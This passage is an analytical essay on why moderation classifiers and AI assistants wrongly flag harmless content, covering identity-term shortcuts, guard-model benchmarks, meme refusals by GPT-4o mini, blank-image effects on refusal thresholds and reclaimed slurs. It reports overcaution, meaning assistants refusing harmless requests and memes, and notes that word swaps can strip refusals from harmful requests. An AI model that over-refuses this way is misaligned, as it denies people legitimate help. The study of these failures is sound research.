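Taken together, terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores on every service and in both sets of sentences. "Gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale compared with "straight", while "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. But "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, below "Being White is fun" at 0.33, and terms for Latino people also tended to score lower than their white counterparts. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data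 contained too little hate against these two groups, which would also explain why the services often missed such hate.

The swap effect does not always match the error rates. Google performed poorly on texts about Muslims, yet swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to its scores. Other words in those texts may have caused the errors, or Google may have set a cautious standard for anything about religion, a category its service returns. There is too little data on disability to use those results, since the templates contained no terms for disabled people and HateXplain supplied only 31 sentences.

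### Tracing the score to particular words

In a third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues hid different combinations of words in each misclassified text and recorded how the service's score changed. They averaged these changes to get each word's contribution, known as its Shapley value. On ToxiGen, the words that contributed most to OpenAI's wrong flags were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's wrong flags, 26 were identity terms. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful texts.

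Two of the researchers then sorted 928 wrong flags by cause. The table shows what share of each service's wrong flags they attributed to each main cause.

| Cause | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur in a harmless or exaggerated use | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
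| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Text was hateful after all | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Researchers unsure | 10% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 11% |

Neutral mentions caused only 6% of Perspective's wrong flags, perhaps because Jigsaw had worked on that problem since 2018. Slurs in harmless uses caused 23%, the highest share of any service. Correcting the shortcut for one list of words apparently does little for other words.

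The shares for reclaimed slurs and dialect depend partly on how many such posts the datasets contained, so small shares do not show that the services handled these posts well. The researchers could also see each word's contribution to the score when they sorted the errors, and they used "neutral mention" for cases where only the group's name had raised the score of an otherwise neutral text. The sorting is therefore not independent evidence that words caused the errors. The swap test is stronger evidence because it does not rely on anyone's reading of the sentence.

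### What has happened to the five services

All these figures describe 2024, and three of the five services have since closed, changed or received a closing date.

Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still compare new systems with it. Its results were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

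Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, just before the tests began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027, according to Microsoft's notice. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the replacement grades sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content by severity instead of giving a yes or no for each type.

OpenAI released its current moderation model in September 2024, a month after the last queries. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation models may still be biased against some demographic groups. For an earlier version, it added 69,000 synthetic examples built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a group such as Latinos and as safe if it was an object such as a black blanket. OpenAI reports that this reduced the bias somewhat and improved the detection of hate. But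 as OpenAI describes them, the templates mention groups only in hateful statements, so they include none of the harmless mentions that Dixon and colleagues added.

Amazon still offers toxicity detection. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* lists three features closed to new customers, and toxicity detection is not one of them. The Google service that Hartmann and colleagues tested ran on PaLM 2, a 2023 language model, and Google told customers in its documentation not to depend on the service's scores for accuracy.

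### Slang that sounds violent

Figurative slang raises the same problem, even when it includes no slur or identity term. A student who "bombs" a test has failed it, and a comedian who "kills" has done well. In April 2026, a user of the OpenAI community forum complained that the word "elimination" in a math question had triggered flags for self-harm and violence. This is only one person's report, and measuring how often this happens requires a test set.

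The usual test is XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024). It contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of "kill a process", which programmers say when they stop a running program. Researchers count how many safe prompts a guard model labels unsafe or an assistant refuses. The unsafe prompts matter because a system that approved everything would produce no false positives.

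The newest results for guard models come from Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. One of their prompts is "How can I not bomb the test at school?" Their earlier guard model, ARBITER, writes out the most plausible harmless and harmful readings of a prompt, then compares them. The new one, LR-Guard, makes the same comparison without writing it out, which is much faster. Both methods force the model to consider a harmless meaning before it decides, which directly answers the criticism that classifiers only react to words.

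| Guard model | Safe prompts wrongly flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 6.8% | 22.5% |
| ARBITER | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| LR-Guard | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Islam and colleagues give only precision and recall for the two Llama Guard models, but the models' false-positive rates can be calculated from those figures and the number of prompts. The newer guards' main advantage is that they miss far fewer unsafe prompts. They are no better than Llama Guard 3 at avoiding false alarms on safe ones, and the gap between ARBITER and LR-Guard is two prompts out of 250.

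These low rates suggest that guard models now handle well-known figures of speech, but they don't show that the models rarely flag harmless text in general. The version of LR-Guard in the table wrongly flagged 40% of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0, another safety dataset, though some of those errors probably reflect different definitions of "unsafe". XSTest also uses phrases that have been common for decades, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle new slang.

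Single words still influence whether assistants refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a November study of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, found that replacing particular words removed some refusals, even of harmful requests, at all five model sizes. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) ran XSTest on assistants with different added defenses. For the older Qwen3, the choice of defense made little difference to wrong refusals, which suggests that they came mainly from the model's original training.

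### Bad labels or a bad shortcut

The two explanations call for different fixes. If labelers mistake harmless speech for hostile speech, better-informed labelers should reduce the errors. But a classifier can learn a shortcut even when every label is correct, as in the invented forum, and the fix then is to change which examples it learns from.

The swap test favors the shortcut explanation, because few labelers would probably mark "Being gay is great" as hateful, yet the word "gay" raised the score on every service. The shortcut also explains why the same services miss hate that avoids the usual vocabulary, which biased labels alone would not explain. It also fits Sap and colleagues' finding that a classifier wrongly flagged many tweets in African American English (AAE) that its own labelers had not marked as offensive.

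But the shortcut doesn't explain everything in that study. When Sap and colleagues told labelers about a tweet's dialect, the labels changed, before any classifier had learned from them. Labeling errors and errors from the shortcut can also reinforce each other. If labelers mark some harmless uses of a word as offensive, the word becomes even more common among the offensive examples, and its score rises further.

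Outsiders usually cannot separate the two causes in a commercial service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented who labeled Perspective's training data or where all of it came from. Researchers could therefore show that Perspective flagged AAE too often, but not whether the labelers, their instructions or the choice of texts caused this. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labeling guidelines before the service closes.

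## The same argument for memes and reaction images

Labelers unfamiliar with the material and learned shortcuts can cause wrong flags on memes as well as on text, but a meme contains more that a classifier can misread. A meme made from a template combines a picture, the text a user adds and a conventional meaning that neither states. To get the joke in *Is This a Pigeon?*, a viewer has to know that the character is mistaken. A reaction image such as the sad frog often has no text, so the viewer has to rely on the picture and the convention alone.

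### Reading the picture and the text together

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of 10,000 memes built to test whether a system can combine picture and text. It illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a picture of roses but an insult over a picture of a skunk. Changing the text over the skunk to "skunks have a very particular smell" removes the insult.

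The illustration is only mean, but the dataset covers attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. For each hateful meme, trained annotators looked for the smallest change to the picture or text that would make it harmless. Where they changed only the picture, the hateful and harmless versions have the same text, so a classifier that uses only the text gives both the same score and gets one wrong.

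In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and text are combined, and another 40% are harmless twins. BERT, which used only the text, was right 62.8% of the time, and the two models that used only the picture were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The best model that used both was right 69.5% of the time. Even trained people matched the reference label on only 84.7% of the memes.

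The Hateful Memes dataset is a much weaker test of conventional meaning, so a classifier could do well on it and still misread the sad frog. To avoid licensing problems, Kiela and colleagues replaced the original pictures with stock photographs from Getty Images, and they dropped any meme if annotators couldn't find a replacement that preserved its meaning. This would tend to remove templates that depend on one familiar picture. They also removed memes containing slurs, so the dataset doesn't test how a system handles reclaimed ones.

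### The refusals of GPT-4o mini

Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, argue that safety filters can stop an AI assistant from using its ability to process pictures and text together. They tested GPT-4o mini, which became the default model for free ChatGPT users in July 2024, on about 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. They asked the model to describe the picture, state what the text meant, explain how the two interacted and decide whether the meme was hateful. Of the 487 memes with usable results, the model refused to judge 144 (30%), with replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."

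To find the cause, the researchers sent each of the 144 pictures again, replacing the separately typed text with a neutral request to analyze the image. The model refused 72 again and analyzed the other 72. Selvanayagam and Kurti concluded that the picture had triggered half of the original refusals and the text the other half. In their view, two separate filters block memes before the model can process them as a whole. The refused pictures included a photo of Hitler, but also meme formats featuring a laughing Leonardo DiCaprio and the adventurer Bear Grylls, a Pride parade and a photo of Ethiopian Jews.

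The probe does not establish that the text caused the other 72 refusals. Selvanayagam and Kurti never sent the text alone, and attributed those refusals to it by elimination. The combination of picture and text could also have been the trigger, which would mean that the model was reading them together. One of their examples fits this explanation. It pairs a diagram of evolution with the text "indians evolution after15august1947", which gives the date of India's independence. Neither part is alarming alone, but a system that combined them might interpret the meme as comparing Indians to apes.

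The "image-only" version probably still contained the text, because Kiela and colleagues had drawn each meme's text onto its picture, and Selvanayagam and Kurti do not mention removing it. They also replaced the instructions about hateful memes with a neutral request, and that change alone could have ended some of the refusals.

The 72 repeated refusals are harder to dismiss, because the model rejected those pictures under the neutral request as well. But the model may have been avoiding comment on real people rather than reacting to meme formats, since all six refused pictures that the study describes show people. The dataset uses stock photographs, so the DiCaprio picture may be an ordinary photo of the actor instead of the image that people post as a reaction.

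Selvanayagam and Kurti do not report how many of the refused memes were harmless, but their results give a range. Their table is described as excluding refusals, but its entries add up to 487, the total with refusals included. According to an appendix, the researchers counted every refusal as a verdict of "hateful". If the table follows that rule, the model flagged or refused 104 of 362 harmless memes (29%) and 113 of 125 hateful ones. In that case, at most 113 of the 144 refusals were for hateful memes, so the model refused between 31 and 104 harmless ones.

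### The effect of attaching any picture

The GPT-4o mini study also didn't compare its results with those for a picture that means nothing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues made that comparison for 17 open models in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (September 2026). They attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as one about creating an online persona for a prank, and to 655 harmful requests. None of the requests mentioned an image. Some of the models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, which gave 22 settings in all.

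The blank image clearly made 10 settings stricter and 7 looser, and had no clear overall effect in the other 5. For some of these settings, the table shows the share of requests refused without the image and then with it.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3% → 77.6% | 96.9% → 98.5% |
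| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 40.9% → 45.3% | 92.7% → 91.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8% → 27.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% |

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the image changed how readily a model refuses or how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. The refusal threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a lower value means a stricter model, and the ability to tell the requests apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F). The blank image made Qwen3-VL-2B much readier to refuse and somewhat worse at telling the requests apart. Based on the percentages in the table, c fell from about −0.52 to −1.25 and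 d′ from about 1.54 to 1.21.

Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Across the 22 settings, the shift caused by one everyday photo correlated at 0.97 with the shift caused by the blank image. So when an assistant refuses a request that comes with a meme, the meme's content may not be the reason. The presence of a picture cannot explain all of GPT-4o mini's refusals, because every request included one and the model still judged most of the memes. But if OpenAI's model behaves like the open ones, the presence of a picture could have led it to refuse some borderline cases.

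Adding a meme to an everyday request seems to have little effect on whether a model refuses it. In *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) paired real memes with 3,831 harmless requests and tested 14 open models. The models refused between 0.1% and 1.3% of the requests without a meme and between 0% and 3.0% with one. The largest rise was less than two percentage points.

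This result is compatible with the blank-image study. Lee and colleagues used requests that the models almost never refused, so a shift in the threshold could affect few borderline cases. The models in the blank-image study refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of the risky-sounding requests even without a picture. A user who adds a meme to a plain question will probably still get an answer, but some models may refuse if the question is about a prank.

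Both studies measure whether an assistant helps with a request, so they do not show how often a moderation system removes harmless memes from a platform.

### Keywords on memes

Classifiers make the same word-driven errors on memes as on text. Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, trained VisualBERT, an early model for pictures and text, on the Hateful Memes dataset and examined two harmless memes that it flagged as hateful. One had the text "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker" and a picture that included a woman. The other had text about goat meat being very popular in Islamic countries.

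The researchers estimated how much each word pushed the model toward "hateful" and which parts of the picture the model linked to it. In the first meme, "dishwasher" and "sandwich" raised the score, and the model linked both to the woman. In the second, "Islamic" raised the score with little connection to anything in the picture. The first case suggests that a model can combine picture and text and still rely on a shortcut, here treating "dishwasher" next to a woman as sexism. But many people would read that meme as a sexist joke, so the dataset's label may be wrong.

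*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in four newer models, all of which now have successors. For the August 2026 analysis, the researchers used 500 memes from the same dataset, half of them hateful, and asked each model to justify its verdict. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku both flagged a harmless meme that contained the word "Jewish". Claude's justification referred to stereotypical and offensive language, although the researchers found none in the meme.

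A model can also misread a meme's format and still reach the correct verdict. GPT-4o mini rightly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its justification cited the neutral format "white people is this X" as the insult and left out the phrase that made the meme hateful. It might also flag a harmless meme in the same format. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and a few hand-picked cases cannot show how common such errors are.

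Overall, Chowdhury and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless memes and missed 49% of the hateful ones, while Qwen2-7B wrongly flagged 14% and missed 66%. In Selvanayagam and Kurti's study, GPT-4o mini missed 10% of the hateful memes. The two studies used different samples and instructions, and Selvanayagam and Kurti apparently counted refusals as flags, so neither result is a fixed property of the model.

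### How a matching bank repeats one mistake

A model that misclassifies one version of a meme may classify the next version correctly, but a matching bank applies the same decision to every copy it recognizes. A wrong entry therefore does the most damage when the image is popular.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating someone on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick". Sixteen months later, Meta removed the post because a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to an image bank for criminal organizations. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under its rule on violence and incitement instead. Meta told the Oversight Board that both decisions had been wrong.

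Other people lost their copies in the same way. Of the 215 who appealed, 210 (98%) won. But a successful appeal did not remove the image from the bank, so the software kept deleting other copies. Meta requires a second reviewer for this kind of bank, but that had not prevented the mistake. The successful appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board brought the case to Meta's attention. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts only after the Board had selected the case.

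The 215 appeals are a minimum for the number of people affected. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, saying the figure would not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board called the removals "extremely disproportionate", even for a company of Meta's size.

In its response, Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, the company describes several ways to correct a bank through appeals:

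- An "appeals circuit breaker" pauses action on a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, if enough of the appeals succeed, so that reviewers can look at the image again.
- Reviewers can move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which prevents future wrong removals.
- For some established banks, staff pick out images with a high rate of appeals within 48 hours for possible review.
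- A "hygiene sweep", which was still in early testing, uses appeals to look for patterns in the causes of wrong removals.

Because 210 of 215 appeals succeeded, the cartoon would presumably have triggered the circuit breaker early. But not every bank had a circuit breaker, and it works only if people appeal. A small community's in-joke may never draw enough appeals to trigger it.

Meta declined to publish its banks' error rates for each content policy. It argued that the figures could confuse people because later steps in the process may correct earlier errors. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta described a company-wide shift from automated detection toward user reports, along with the first version of a new measure of enforcement precision. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company is also beginning to use more advanced AI systems. Without error rates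 for the banks, outsiders cannot check whether Meta would now take a wrongly banked cartoon out of a bank sooner.

### When people misread the template

A person added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, and reviewers can misread a meme template too. The "two buttons" template shows a sweating character choosing between two red buttons. In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. The user labeled one button "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other with the claim that the Armenians were terrorists who had deserved it.

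According to the Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme* decision, one moderator found that the comment was hate speech, while another found that it broke the rule on cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it under the cruelty rule, then decided on appeal that the hate speech rule applied instead. It treated the second button as an attack on Armenians. Facebook's rules allow users to repeat hateful statements to condemn them, but the company argued that the sweating character could be either condemning or embracing the two statements.

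A majority of the Board disagreed because people usually use the template to set two options side by side and expose a contradiction between them, not to endorse either. A genocide cannot be both a lie and deserved, so the majority read the meme as mocking the Turkish government's position. A minority thought the user's intention was still not clear enough.

Facebook judged the meme by one offensive statement and gave little weight to the format around it, which is similar to the error critics attribute to classifiers. A classifier trained on that decision would have learned from a misreading, as may also happen when outsiders label African American English (AAE). However, knowing the template does not settle every case, since the Board's members had the user's explanation and 23 public comments and still disagreed.

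The Board recommended that moderators of satire get enough time and access to Facebook's local teams. It also found that Facebook had never published its exception for satire. Facebook later agreed to add the exception to its public rules, as Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content* reported.

Moderators also make mistakes when they judge only part of a post. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* concerns an Instagram post that split a political poem across several images. Moderators assessed only the image that contained slurs, and Meta wrongly removed part of the poem. The Board recommended that moderators see all the images in such a post before deciding. A classifier that scored each image separately would miss the same context.

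### Looking up the template

One possible remedy is to give the software the conventional meaning it lacks. The 5,220 templates that Bates and colleagues collected come with 49,531 examples and information such as each template's origin and meaning. They find the template closest to a given meme using CLIP, a model that turns similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. The software can then retrieve that template's description.

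The lookup often finds the right template. Bates and colleagues inspected the 500 closest matches in each of four meme datasets. In the dataset with the best results, the meme was the template itself or a customized version of it in 62% of the matches. In the dataset with the worst results, this was true of 30% of the matches, and half were irrelevant, partly because not every meme uses a template.

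They then used the templates to reorganize the training data, to try to stop a model from succeeding by memorizing templates. Versions of the same template could not appear in both the data a model learned from and the data used to choose the best version of the model. The results were mixed. On a set of memes about the 2016 US presidential election, the score for detecting offensive memes (F1, which combines precision with the share of offensive memes caught) rose from 63.6 to 66.2. But it also rose to 65.0 when they removed the same number of training memes at random, and the results varied by several points between runs. On one test of misogyny detection, the same method lowered the score from 71.8 to 68.7.

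These results do not show that the knowledge base reduces wrong flags. Bates and colleagues report no false-positive rates, and a model's F1 score can rise because it misses fewer harmful memes, even if it flags just as many harmless ones. The reorganized data also did not give the model the meaning of any template. LLaVA, a model from 2023, still performed poorly when they added information from the knowledge base to its prompts. They did not test newer models, whose training may already cover the most popular templates.

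A more direct test would run a current model on the same harmless memes with and without the template descriptions and count the wrong flags. The result would depend partly on whether the lookup finds the right entry. The knowledge base lists the sad frog separately from Pepe, so a correct match would indicate that the commuter is expressing disappointment. A match to the general Pepe entry could introduce the link to the alt-right and make a wrong flag more likely.

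## The view that meaning depends on who is speaking

A database can supply the usual meaning of a meme template, but it can't determine whether the greeting in the group chat is friendly, because the same words could be abuse if a stranger sent them. A classifier that receives only the text gives both messages the same score, so it either flags the greeting or misses the abuse.

On this view, better labels and more varied training data cannot remove the error, because the meaning depends on who is speaking and the text does not include that information. Even a labeler who knows the community well has the same difficulty without knowing who wrote the post.

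### How a slur is reclaimed

In *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), the philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two main kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of the targeted group openly adopt the slur as a name for themselves and present it to everyone else as acceptable. "Queer" is the standard example. In insular reclamation, members use the slur among themselves to express closeness in the face of oppression and do not offer it to outsiders. The n-word is the standard example.

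*Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) summarizes Jeshion's four-stage account of how a slur is reclaimed. The word starts with a settled derogatory meaning. Some speakers then use it in a new way, and others imitate them. Eventually a new convention either replaces the old one or exists beside it, and both meanings can stay in use for a long time.

In the 1980s, "queer" was a common and harmful slur for gay and trans people. Activists reclaimed it in response to the homophobia surrounding AIDS and a rise in anti-gay crime. At New York's 1990 Pride parade, they handed out a flyer, "Queers Read This", that urged readers to unite under the word. They meant the word to be confrontational, but most people now use it as an umbrella term that outsiders may use. Jusińska, drawing on the linguist Jacquelyn Rahman, traces in-group uses of the n-word to enslaved people, and outsiders still may not use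 it in a friendly sense. A classifier can therefore usually ignore who wrote "queer", but it must consider who wrote the n-word.

*Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs* (Ritchie, 2017) proposes that only some speakers can use a reclaimed slur in its friendly sense because that sense contains a hidden "we". When a Brazil fan says "we won", the sentence means that Brazil won, and an Argentina fan cannot use those words to say the same thing. Similarly, an outsider cannot use a reclaimed slur to mean "one of us". Ritchie points out that ordinary ambiguity does not restrict speakers in this way, since anyone can use "duck" for either the bird or the movement. If a slur simply had two meanings, an outsider should be able to choose the friendly one.

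According to a rival theory, the echoic account, members of the targeted group echo the bigot's word ironically to mock or reject the attitude behind it, so the word does not need a second meaning. Listeners recognize the irony because the speaker belongs to the group that the word attacks. An outsider may despise the bigot just as much but cannot make this as clear, especially to someone who overhears. Jusińska combines the two theories, arguing that irony helps start the change and repeated use turns it into a new meaning.

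A classifier would need the speaker's group membership if Ritchie's account is right, but evidence of the speaker's attitude if the echoic account is right. Membership is only the most common evidence of that attitude. Luvell Anderson's *Calling, Addressing, and Appropriation* finds both kinds of theory unsatisfactory and explains in-group uses of the n-word through the shared practices of a community. On that view, even membership would be a rough guide, since not every Black person takes part in the same practices.

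Some members of a targeted group reject reclamation altogether. Ritchie cites the writer Jabari Asim, who argues that Black people who embrace the language of their own dehumanization remain shackled to white delusions. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy had earlier taken the opposite position, arguing that many politically progressive African Americans use the n-word to defy racial subordination. Asim could still object to a post even if he knew that the speaker was Black and meant well.

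### One sentence, two speakers

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) cites an early finding by Oliva and colleagues that Perspective API gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, a televised drag competition, than to tweets by white nationalists. Some of the gap may reflect swearing by the drag queens or polite wording by the white nationalists, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from reclaimed words.

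Dorn and colleagues started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They chose 109 that contained an apparently harmless use of a slur but that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic. They then replaced the slur in each tweet with eight LGBTQ+ terms in turn, from "queer" to words that remain taboo. Two of six gender-queer labelers judged whether each resulting sentence would be harmful coming from a member of the group the term refers to, and separately whether it would be harmful coming from an outsider.

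The labelers marked 15.5% of the sentences as harmful when the speaker was a member and 82.4% when the speaker was an outsider. If both percentages describe the same sentences, the correct label depends on the speaker for at least 66.9% of them. A classifier given only the text would mislabel one version of each of those sentences. If members and outsiders posted equally often, it would misjudge at least a third of all posts. Members probably write most sentences like these, so a classifier that allowed them all would misjudge a smaller share, but it would miss the outsiders' abuse.

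However, part of this gap came from the instructions. Dorn and colleagues gave the labelers eleven criteria for harm, and nine of them, including the pejorative use of a slur, applied only to outsiders. The sentences also came from tweets that the researchers had picked because they seemed harmless coming from the people who wrote them. The speaker clearly mattered to the labelers, but the gap could have been much smaller with a different definition of harm or an ordinary sample of posts.

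The labelers also did not treat every outsider's use as harmful. They were more lenient when the outsider was quoting someone, discussing the word or objecting to another person's use of it. Members' posts mostly drew a "harmful" label when they applied the slur to somebody else. So the text of a post still helps in judging whether a slur is harmful, though it is rarely enough on its own.

Dorn and colleagues tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral) that have all since had successors. They gave the language models either a plain prompt or a longer one that stated whether the author was a member and included four worked examples with explanations. In each cell of the table, the first figure is from the plain prompt and the second is from the longer one.

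| Model | Member's posts: flags that were correct | Member's posts: harmful ones caught | Outsider's posts: harmful ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18% → 31% | 97% → 90% | 64% → 53% |
| LLaMA 2 | 19% → 40% | 90% → 78% | 54% → 81% |
| Mistral | 24% → 32% | 65% → 28% | 32% → 49% |

Even with the longer prompt, most flags on members' posts were wrong, though some models improved substantially. If 15.5% of the members' posts were harmful, GPT-3.5's figures imply that it flagged about 80% of the harmless ones under the plain prompt and about 40% under the longer one. But the longer prompt also made GPT-3.5 miss more of the outsiders' harmful posts. Stating who the author was, without the examples, helped little with members' posts.

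The models' scores also depended on the words themselves, as critics of keyword shortcuts would expect. Under the plain prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the labelers' judgments. Missing information about the speaker cannot explain that difference, because the labelers judged the same sentences.

Some posts show that their author belongs to the group they discuss. In one template, the author does this with the word "us", joking that not everyone in the group can code and that "some of us are actually really dumb". Without the longer prompt, only 4% to 8% of each system's flags on 464 sentences of this kind were correct. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the language models fail to use such cues. But their published figures imply that only 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful, and when harmful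 sentences are that rare, even a fairly careful model's flags would be mostly wrong. The same figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless sentences. That rate is very high, but it is lower than the model's rate on members' posts in general, so the cues may have had some effect.

### When members disagree

If the speaker's identity determined what a post means, community members who knew that identity should mostly agree on the meaning. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, whose title uses the online shorthand for "if you know, you know". They chose 300 posts, 100 each for the f-word, the n-word and the b-word, from about 12,000 posts on Twitter, now X, and from existing hate speech datasets.

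The labelers were Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women, and each labeled posts containing one slur that their own community had reclaimed. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks of people who work in AI. Of the 54 people who answered the screening survey, 21 completed the task, so each word had six to nine labelers. The researchers also interviewed seven of the 21.

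The labelers answered up to seven questions about each post. The first questions covered the kind of reclamation, whether the use was derogatory, whom the slur targeted and the context in which it appeared, with an optional second context. In the last two, the labelers said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if a member had written it, and if an outsider had.

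Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement that researchers observe (Dₒ) with the disagreement they would expect if the same answers fell at random (Dₑ):

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce. If two labelers disagree on 40% of posts and chance alone would make them disagree on 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. Researchers usually treat 0.80 as high.

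| | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, all questions together | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Alpha, is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Alpha, report if a member wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Alpha, report if an outsider wrote it? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| "Yes, report" answers, member | 29% | 24% | 41% |
| "Yes, report" answers, outsider | 56% | 54% | 56% |

People chose "report" more often when they imagined the author as an outsider instead of a member, by about 30 percentage points for the n-word, 28 for the f-word and 16 for the b-word. Yet about a quarter of the answers were to report a Black author for using the n-word, and nearly half were to leave an outsider's post alone. Even if a classifier had exact information about who was speaking, its designers would still have to choose which members' judgments it should follow. The majority vote that Chance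 and Chang used in *Policy Over Purpose* produces a single answer but hides the minority's disagreement.

Labelers can agree often and still have a low alpha, because alpha discounts agreement expected by chance. The published answers imply that two labelers agreed about 70% of the time on whether to report a member's post with the n-word, even though alpha was only 0.17, and slightly less than half the time for an outsider's post. Black labelers were therefore most divided over outsiders' use of the n-word, which should be easy to judge under the simple version of the view.

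Some of the disagreement may come from the labeling task. The labelers received written definitions but no training, and some spoke English as a second language. Some posts also used the words in unrelated senses, such as the b-word for a dog or a form of the f-word for cigarettes. Two labelers read a post about people wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways, because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other saw only nonsense. With so few labelers for each word, one unusual labeler could also shift alpha noticeably.

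Chance and colleagues say their results do not generalize to whole communities. AI networks draw on people with similar education and some knowledge of content moderation, so a broader sample might disagree even more, or less if people who study moderation have unusually varied opinions about it. Still, a rule that relies on all members reaching the same verdict fails among these 21.

The labelers in the 2024 study, also recruited through Queer in AI, agreed much more. Two of them gave the same verdict on 83% of members' posts, and agreement was still high after correcting for chance. But Dorn and colleagues gave labelers a detailed definition of harm and dropped 88 cases in which one labeler saw clear harm and the other saw none. Chance and colleagues instead asked what each person would want and kept the disagreements. Part of the difference in agreement probably comes from the standard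 people applied rather than how they understood the posts.

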